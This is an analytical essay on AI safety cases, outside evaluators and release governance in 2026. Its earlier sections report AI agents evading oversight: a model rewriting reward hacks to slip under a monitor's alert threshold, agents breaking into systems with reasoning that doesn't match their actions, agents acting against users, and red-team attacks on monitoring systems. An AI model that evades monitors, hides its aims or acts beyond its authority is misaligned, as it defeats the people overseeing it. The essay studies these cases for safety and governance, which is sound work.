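The first step is simple logic. The others combine measurement with judgement:

| Step | What Anthropic measured | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Its monitor caught about 90 percent of a set of known reward hacks often enough to raise a severe alert | Whether the worst kinds of misalignment would leave signs in the training data |
| Tests and use | Behaviour in simulations and in real work | Whether these covered the situations that matter |
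| Keeping secrets | Success on secret side tasks rose from about 0 to 3.8 percent in one test, on runs with long written reasoning | Whether these tasks resemble hiding a goal of its own |
| Monitoring | The same tests of secrecy, and tests of the monitors | Whether "moderate confidence" in catching an attempt is enough |
| Overall risk | No direct measurement | How to combine everything above |

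Some of the measurements are informative. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test to see whether the model would behave worse. The model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview try to disguise reward hacks that the training monitor had reliably caught. With up to ten rounds of rewriting and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40 percent of them below the threshold for a severe alert. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train the model against the monitor.

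The argument depends heavily on the model being bad at secrecy. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6 also relied on that model's limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans. By April, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might be capable of every task in Anthropic's six pathways, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Anthropic mostly stopped relying on the model's limits, except in secrecy and reliability.

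Both halves of the case still depend on the assumption that the model can't keep secrets, since a model that could might fool the audit as well as the monitors. If each half has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and the two are independent, both are wrong 0.25 percent of the time. But if half of that 5 percent comes from the shared assumption, both are wrong at least 2.5 percent of the time, or ten times as often.

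Anthropic itself describes weaknesses in the evidence on secrecy. The side-task tests put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep than a goal acquired in training. A technical error also exposed the model's written reasoning to the reward code in about 8 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes, and Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected that reasoning. When a related model, Mythos 5, broke into real systems, Anthropic found that the model's written reasoning didn't match its actions.

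Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also focuses on the inference from a clean audit to the absence of hidden goals. It doesn't consider current audits critical, because it thinks models at the level of Mythos are unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If that is right, Anthropic's conclusion could be correct even though the audit provided little support for it. But a developer couldn't count on the same audit for a much more capable model.

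Even the numbers in these reports may be judgements. In February, Anthropic claimed that its training didn't reward power-seeking. To support this, it had Claude Opus 4.5 score its training tasks from 0 to 100 for this danger, and no task scored above 18. But Anthropic had no precise definition of a task narrow enough to be safe and relied on intuition to decide, so the scores are an AI model's opinion.

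The August report tried to be more systematic. As Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it divides the main risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each, the risk is

p × h × u,

where p is the probability that it occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic then gives its conclusions mostly in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

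The formula also makes it easy to estimate u without considering how the misalignment went unnoticed. Anthropic thinks it somewhat likely that it could prevent catastrophic harm from widespread misalignment it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz disagrees, because such misalignment would already have escaped the company's attempts to detect it. A monitor that stops nine in ten harmful actions by ordinary models might stop hardly any by a model that had already evaded detection in the audit. His objection seems right, and it means u should be much higher for hidden misalignment than for known misalignment.

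He also attacks the claim that the listed pathways, which by then number eight, are sufficient. A developer prepares for the dangers on its list, so its success against those is little evidence that it can handle the ones it missed. The list would be better evidence if someone else had drawn up part of it and kept that part from the people designing the safeguards.

### What safety engineers object to

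Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start work on the safety case before they build the system, and that work shapes the design. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and firing birds at its engines is only one step in showing this. Many AI safety cases instead concern a finished model and come close to arguing that it is safe because the developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. This is close to the search for known dangers that safety cases were supposed to improve on.

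Anthropic can reply that its reports do cover development, including checks on training tasks before training and a policy of not training against its monitors. But the April update quotes an admission that the company wasn't aware of Mythos Preview's level of risk when it first chose to deploy the model internally. A case that began with the design might have addressed that risk earlier.

The aircraft comparison also has limits. Engineers know fairly well why a thicker spar makes a wing stronger, but nobody can say with similar confidence which training choices make a model honest. Records of careful choices are worth having, but they are still weaker evidence in an AI safety case than in aviation, so an AI safety case has to rely more on tests.

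Another disagreement is over fixed rules. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn the lessons of safety cases into hard standards where they can, like the aviation rule that a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles with a specified reliability. Feakins and colleagues object that rigid rules defeat the purpose of safety cases, which is to give operators flexibility. For AI, a rule that names particular tests would go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's tests have. But a flexible standard gives developers more room to choose the argument that suits them.

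### Arguing toward a conclusion already reached

A company usually writes a safety case because it wants to use or release the system. Engineers call a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, worries that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and would rather have developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to badly done cases.

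Anthropic's risk ratings are a rough test of whether its conclusion is fixed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and the February report used almost the same words. The April rating was still "very low", despite the big jump in capability. Axios reported that the company raised its rating to "low" in August, citing the summer's cybersecurity incidents.

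So the rating does respond to evidence, but it moved one step only after real break-ins. Mowshowitz complains that in several places the August report concedes a version of his objections without changing its conclusions. The February report also defends continued development and release partly because they keep Anthropic in a position to do beneficial things. That reason could justify continuing at considerably higher risk, and the report sets no numerical limit on the risk it could justify.

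One remedy is to have someone argue the other side. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft crashed, the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would look for ways the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues propose using both safety cases and risk cases. An independent team would write the case against the system, and the two sides would argue in front of the evaluators. Regulators would fund the critics so that the critics put in at least as much expert effort as the developer.

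Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. Regulators have a reason to reconsider them for AI, because the system under review may have helped write its own safety case. Outside reviews such as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) already provide some of this scrutiny, but they review the developer's argument rather than build a rival one from scratch. A developer can also say in advance which findings would change its mind, and the Mythos Preview update has a section on this.

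### Whether the science is ready

Ajeya Cotra's objection applies even if everyone involved is honest. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to support the claims a safety case needs. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only its test scores. Companies' claims are so general that nobody can cleanly verify or disprove them. She wants investigators to form hypotheses about the risk, look for many kinds of evidence, publish as much of it as possible, and wait to set shared standards until people understand the risk better.

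This is a strong objection to the top-level claim in Anthropic's argument, because almost nothing short of a catastrophe could show that "very low" was the wrong description of the risk. The objection applies less to the lower-level claims. For example, another team with the same access could repeat the test in which a monitor caught 90 percent of known reward hacks, and could get a different result.

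Writing out the whole argument can also help produce the evidence Cotra wants. Writing the debate sketch turned a vague worry about deceptive training into the specific research problem of showing that a model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward. A list of test results would not have made that gap in the evidence so obvious.

The harder disagreement is over what to do in the meantime. Cotra thinks companies that carry on should slow down as needed to manage their own safety, and doubts that they can reliably bound the risk even over months. If the burden of proof is on the developer, then a developer that can't complete the safety case for a model should not use that model to develop its successor, even if it can reasonably say that the science isn't ready.

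## Who should judge the evidence

If a developer has to complete a safety case before it goes ahead, somebody has to decide whether the case is complete. For now that is usually the developer. A better judge would be able to see the evidence and understand it, would have nothing to gain from a particular answer, and could stop the release if the answer was no. Every candidate falls short somewhere:

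| Judge | Access | Competence | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | High | None | Complete |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Varies a lot | Weak if the client chooses and pays | None, unless a law or contract adds it |
| Non-profit evaluator | Whatever the company grants | High, but few staff | Takes no fee, but needs the company's goodwill | None |
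| Government body | Can demand it where the law allows | High in a few institutes | Free of the company, but not of politics | Yes, where the law allows |
| Scientists at large | Published material | High | Mostly good | None |
| The public | Published summaries | Can judge what risk is worth taking, but rarely the tests | Good | Indirect and slow |

The developer has an obvious conflict of interest, but its knowledge is hard to replace. Anthropic's own staff found the company's fourth break-in and could replay the incidents to learn why each model had misbehaved, neither of which an outsider could have done with only the final report.

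A hired auditor can see much of the same material under contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture, a consulting firm, as one of its evaluators. The danger is that a client can shop around for a favorable auditor. Suppose each of five firms has an independent 20 percent chance of approving a bad safety case. A developer that picks one firm at random gets approval 20 percent of the time, while a developer that consults all five and hires the one with the most favorable view gets it 67 percent of the time. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditor.

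Government testers don't depend on developers for business, so they can publish unfavorable findings without risking a contract. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites an August report by Britain's AI Security Institute that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorized actions during its hacking tests. However, the institute can't keep either company's model off the market.

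### Scientists and the public

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, would leave the decision to scientists and the public. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't explain how to measure either.

The scientific half could be modeled on climate science. At a panel summarized in dig.watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Stephen Clare, a lead author of the International AI Safety Report, compared that report to the work of the UN's climate panel. More than 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies back the AI report. But such a report reviews published research, so it can't be used to judge a model that a company finished last week. Scientists could more realistically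 agree on methods, such as how many planted flaws an audit has to catch before anyone relies on it. Evaluators could then apply the agreed method to each new model.

The public has a claim to a say because everyone bears the risk, and no experiment can settle how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit. But few people can tell whether 10,000 clean trials are enough, so it makes sense to split the decision. People with access and expertise would estimate the risk, and a government answerable to voters would set the limit. This works only if the estimate is honest and reasonably precise. Current estimates aren't precise, so a government that set a limit today would still have to choose which experts to believe.

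### What outsiders could do at OpenAI

METR's work is the best evidence of what outside investigators can achieve. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in three people: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, working under contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

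The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. They couldn't tell from these what share of the agents had joined the attack, because the search was less likely to pick up agents that stayed out of it. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity.

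Shortly before the investigation, METR had described the access that a thorough inquiry would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the list, and the investigators got only part of it:

| What METR wanted | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents |
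| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the research model either. The company also set the dates the inquiry covered, which left out the message boards agents had used since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The inquiry also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, what fixes it planned, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could therefore explain in detail what the agents had done and what they wrote about their reasons, but they couldn't say whether the next model would do it again, which is what someone deciding on a release most needs to know.

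OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR was free to describe the terms of the engagement, and it stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions.

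A more serious weakness is that AI agents did most of the reading. There was far too much text for the three investigators to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. In one case, an agent involved in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the analysts didn't explicitly call this deceptive. The investigators didn't notice their AI analysts lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Having another developer's model repeat part of the analysis would be a fairly easy check.

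### From single reviews to assessors inside the company

An outside evaluator can also compare companies, which no developer can do alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. METR tested internal models and could read their chains of thought, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary. Each company received a private report and decided which of its confidential evidence METR could publish, but none had editorial control. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A reviewer who saw only one company might have attributed such incidents to that company's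 training.

Some of METR's work tests safeguards by attacking them. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor the companies' internal agents. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. This is probably the most useful kind of outside evidence about containment, because there is little room to argue over what a successful attack means.

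Reviews of a developer's written argument depend much more on the terms they are done under. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For the section on automated research, METR also had extensive confidential data from its assessment of the pace of progress. That data let METR challenge the company on whether the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

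If a company can veto the publication of reviews, the published ones are less informative, even if it never uses the veto. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, three of them are critical, and it suppresses two of those. The public sees eight reviews, seven of them favourable, and can't tell whether the company suppressed any or commissioned only eight and published them all.

In October Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's assessments and brought six METR researchers into the company. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. The researchers get company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can still demand redactions in a few categories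 agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

The research group GovAI had recommended similar arrangements a few weeks earlier. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that assessors should examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising an alarm. The alarm procedure may matter more than the reports, because six of Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods fit into a quarter. An assessor who finds a serious problem on day ten of a waiting period needs to reach someone that week who can extend it.

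Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

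METR's conduct since then is some evidence against the worst version of this criticism. In November it published its disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold, and it had already concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the February report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. But METR still lacks the authority of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, to whom Anthropic compares it. A bank can't send its examiners home because their power comes from the law, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR also hasn't always wanted that role. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

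### Publishing the evidence itself

Cotra wants to minimize how much readers have to trust the evaluator. On this view, an evaluator should publish the evidence behind its conclusions so that other scientists can interpret it themselves. They would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but not that it had judged every hard question correctly.

Publishing detailed evaluations would let AI companies learn from each other. Their researchers already read competitors' safety reports for practical ideas, but those reports seldom contain enough detail to copy a method and test whether it works. Publication would also let scientists who have no stake in faster development examine the evidence. And it would expose bad evaluators, because readers can't tell a careful investigation from a lenient one when an evaluator publishes only a verdict. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief,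 says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Two of METR's reports show that how well outside readers can judge the evidence depends on the subject. Cotra thinks that anyone who reads the OpenAI report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as its authors can, even though they left out their prompts and code. This is much harder with the assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress, which is heavily redacted. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

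Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to avoid speeding up other developers, and they are hard to dismiss. The best evidence that a company's models are improving themselves often describes how they do it, which is what a competitor would need. Publication therefore works worst for the systems that most need outside scrutiny. A second evaluator with the same access could partly make up for this by reading the redacted material and reporting whether it reached the same conclusion. This would reduce Anthropic's confidentiality somewhat, but far less than publication would.

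Security is the other objection. A detailed account of how an agent fooled a monitor helps attackers, and it may end up in later models' training data. A company can reasonably delay publishing such an account until it has fixed the flaw. Sharing secrets with evaluators also makes the evaluators targets. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run up charges on public AI models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time. This risk is a good reason to have evaluators work on the developer's machines, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a weaker reason to deny them access.

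### Whether the tested model is the released one

A careful verdict is worth little if the developer then releases something else. Audrey Tang, who set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, raises this problem in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026). A model called "4.5" today may differ from the model called "4.5" tomorrow, and an outsider can't confirm that either is the one the inspectors saw. Tang proposes three steps:

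1. The developer publishes a hash of every version it deploys as part of the model's name. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The model also has to be able to run deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same output and others can replay a test.
2. The safety tests run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can certify what ran inside it. It keeps complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs, in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.
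3. The developer places an exact copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to when it will become public, for example once public models are already ahead of it on every risk that developers track. Anyone can then check the hash and the transcripts.

Until the escrowed copy of the model becomes public, a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic method, could show that the model produced a particular answer without revealing its weights.

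Deterministic replay also allows a simple spot check. An auditor could keep a secret list of prompts with the tested model's answers, and send the same prompts to the public service after release. If a substitute model would answer 1 prompt in 100 differently, 300 prompts have about a 95 percent chance of exposing it, but if it would differ on only 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 prompts for the same chance. A published hash would catch small changes better, provided the auditor can verify that the service is running the model with that hash.

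A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the instructions and software around the model, which OpenAI's experiments after the July incident showed can greatly change how it behaves. Two services with identical weights could therefore carry very different risks, so the published identity should also cover the model's instructions, monitors and tools. A developer could also get around the sealed record by rehearsing the tests elsewhere, retraining the model until it passed, and recording only the last run.

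For a system that keeps improving itself, the hash would change with each checkpoint, and no auditor could test every checkpoint. But with a public list of hashes, outsiders could at least count how many versions had been deployed without an audit.

### Who can legally refuse a release

As of December 2026, American law doesn't explicitly require developers to get anyone's permission before releasing a model. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Microsoft, where Suleyman drew his red lines, is not one of them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due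 until January 31, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a standard to apply.

The federal government has nevertheless stopped a release. A June executive order called for a voluntary scheme that lets the government access leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing.

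The Trump administration's AI testing framework has real power, but it is a poor model for judging evidence. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), officials wouldn't disclose how it works. Developers can't prepare a safety case without knowing the criteria, and the public can't tell whether officials assessed containment and alignment or something else.

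State laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that acting too early may lock in bad rules while waiting may leave people exposed, so the law lets companies design their own precautions but gives public bodies ways to check their claims. The report also says that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and address the new problems of recursive self-improvement.

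New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. None of the three laws makes release depend on a regulator's or auditor's approval.

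The European Union's code of practice expects developers to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. It allows exceptions, including one for a developer that has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The code is voluntary, but it is backed by the binding AI Act, under which the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine developers that don't comply. This is the clearest published power to take a model off the market, but it doesn't require approval before release, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

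None of these rules gives an outsider a veto over internal deployment, when a model may already be working on its successor.

### Pressures on the judges

A judge can have good access and formal independence and still have reasons to go easy on a company. The most familiar reason is money. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR doesn't take payment for its assessments, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. But METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for research as well as for evaluations. A company that has never paid METR a fee could still hurt it badly by withdrawing that support.

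Skilled people are scarcer than money. An evaluator quoted in *The situation we are in* calls METR and similar groups "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development, and says they cannot keep up with the assessments that companies and governments request. The same few people also move between the different kinds of judge. By the time the Carnegie report on California's law came out, one of its writers had joined the state's emergency-services office, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but a reviewer may be assessing a future employer.

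Governments draw on the same small pool of outside evaluators. METR belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety, is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR's methods miss a danger, several official judges may miss it too, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

Evaluators' dependence on companies for access is harder to remove. In its report on the OpenAI incident, METR admitted it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Any evaluator that a company can decline to invite back would face the same pressure. A legal right of entry would remove much of that pressure.

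Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

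The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something that company rules forbid. Other employees could become more cautious without knowing who is right. METR's investigators had relied on nine OpenAI researchers to explain how the company had put together its data, and they asked for more data when the explanations revealed gaps. If researchers have to guess which answers could get them fired, an evaluator may not find out which data to ask for. Companies and evaluators should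 agree in writing, before an assessment starts, on what staff may tell the evaluators and who settles doubtful cases.

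## What developers have promised and how the promises are assessed

No outside evaluator can yet reliably stop a bad release, so restraint depends mostly on developers' promises. They have made these in interviews, safety frameworks (published policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions) and codes of conduct. The same company may promise different things in each.

### Six questions for any release promise

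1. **Trigger:** What event or level of ability brings the promise into force?
2. **Evidence:** What does the company have to show, and how strongly?
3. **Action:** What must it do if it can't show this? It might have to stop training, hold back a release or only publish a report.
4. **Decision:** Who determines whether the model has reached the trigger and whether the evidence is good enough?
5. **Exceptions:** When may the company go ahead anyway?
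6. **Visibility:** If the company broke the promise, would anyone outside find out?

A restaurant that promises to close if its kitchen becomes unsafe can always say that the kitchen is safe. If it promised to close whenever a fridge stays above 8 degrees for two hours, and let an inspector read the fridge's log, it would find it much harder to argue that it should stay open. The fridge promise covers far less, but customers can find out whether the restaurant kept it.

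### Microsoft's pledge

Suleyman has answered most of these questions poorly in interviews. His trigger is superintelligence, which he has defined in more than one way, and the evidence he would require ranges from confidence to proof. In 2025 he spoke of holding back a release or stopping development, and in 2026 of not building the system at all. He didn't say who would decide. He also mentioned no exceptions, but a company can still make exceptions it hasn't described in advance.

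Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, is much more concrete. Under it, the company tests whether its most capable models can hack, work autonomously on tasks such as AI research, or help to make weapons of mass destruction. If a model poses a high risk, Microsoft has to add safeguards, and its executives decide whether to go ahead. If the company can't sufficiently reduce a risk, it has to pause development and deployment until it can.

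The framework's commitment to stop is real, but it differs from the one Suleyman described. It is based on what a model can do and whether safeguards make the risk acceptable, whereas his red lines also require evidence about the system's aims. A model with good safeguards and unknown aims could pass under the framework even though his pledge would forbid its release.

In September 2026 Microsoft added a code of conduct for developing models. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that it centres on control of models and on human primacy, with a clear chain of command and a set of constraints. These could make the aim of alignment more precise, because testers need to know whose instructions a model should follow before they can tell whether it does. But a chain of command doesn't by itself determine how much evidence of obedience Microsoft needs before a release.

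Suleyman made a new point about visibility when he told Herrera that AI companies should coordinate, and that this means "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He also listed obstacles to placing evaluators inside companies, such as finding a neutral party and defining what the arrangement would involve. Disclosing capabilities would help outsiders tell when a model had reached a trigger, but they would still need other evidence to judge whether it was contained and aligned.

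Suppose Microsoft builds an agent that does half of the company's AI research, chooses its own experiments and runs for a week at a time. The pledge wouldn't apply under Suleyman's strictest definition, because the agent can't outperform all humans combined, but it arguably would under his definition by three capabilities. Under the framework, Microsoft would test the agent's autonomy, add safeguards and let executives decide whether to release it. If they did, no published criterion would settle whether Microsoft had crossed its red line.

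### What the other policies require

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more detailed. The table shows what each requires for AI systems that automate AI research. It is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
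|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models could replace its researchers, or progress doubles because of AI | "High" or "Critical" ability to improve AI | A "critical capability level" for speeding up or automating AI research |
| Evidence | A risk report every three to six months | A case that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | A safety case |
| Action | Carry out listed security, monitoring and alignment work | At Critical, halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Hold back release, and for advanced levels large-scale internal use, until the safety case is adequate |
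| Decision | Company leaders, and in some cases the board and a separate trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company's own governance bodies |
| Exceptions | Stronger measures depend on competitors | Requirements may change if a competitor releases a risky system without similar safeguards | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| Visibility | Redacted public reports, a yearly outside check of procedures | Published safety reports | Published safety reports |

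OpenAI and DeepMind promise firmer action than Anthropic, but Anthropic promises to publish more of its reasoning. Each company decides for itself whether a model has reached the point at which its promises take effect. Outsiders who think a company has misjudged its model can say so, but they can't trigger the promises.

The exceptions for competitors are understandable, since a company that alone keeps strict safeguards may lose customers without making the world much safer. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* singled out OpenAI's clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure. But one company's decision to relax its safeguards can trigger such clauses at other companies. Suppose five developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping strict safeguards while everyone else does. The chance that all five keep them is about 59 percent.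 In the other 41 percent of cases, at least one relaxes its safeguards, and every other company with such a clause may then do the same.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, so they can loosen or tighten a promise without breaking it. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it downgraded persuasion as a danger. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite, this time as part of tightening its standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

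### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and required the next level when a model reached a given ability. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it fell behind on safeguards.

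Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, dropped that language and instead separated what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promised regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated public goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. It also made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that other developers are doing the same.

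Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change:

- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
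- Governments had moved slowly. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, and its own uncertainty made for a weak case.
- One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organization RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and calls it "currently not possible".

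Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful developers will set the pace of development.

The argument from ambiguity is weaker than the others. A promise to hold back without adequate safeguards is meant to put the burden of uncertainty on the developer, so it works as intended when tests can't show whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic had acted this way in 2025, when it added safeguards without being sure that a model needed them. But it couldn't use that uncertainty to persuade anyone else.

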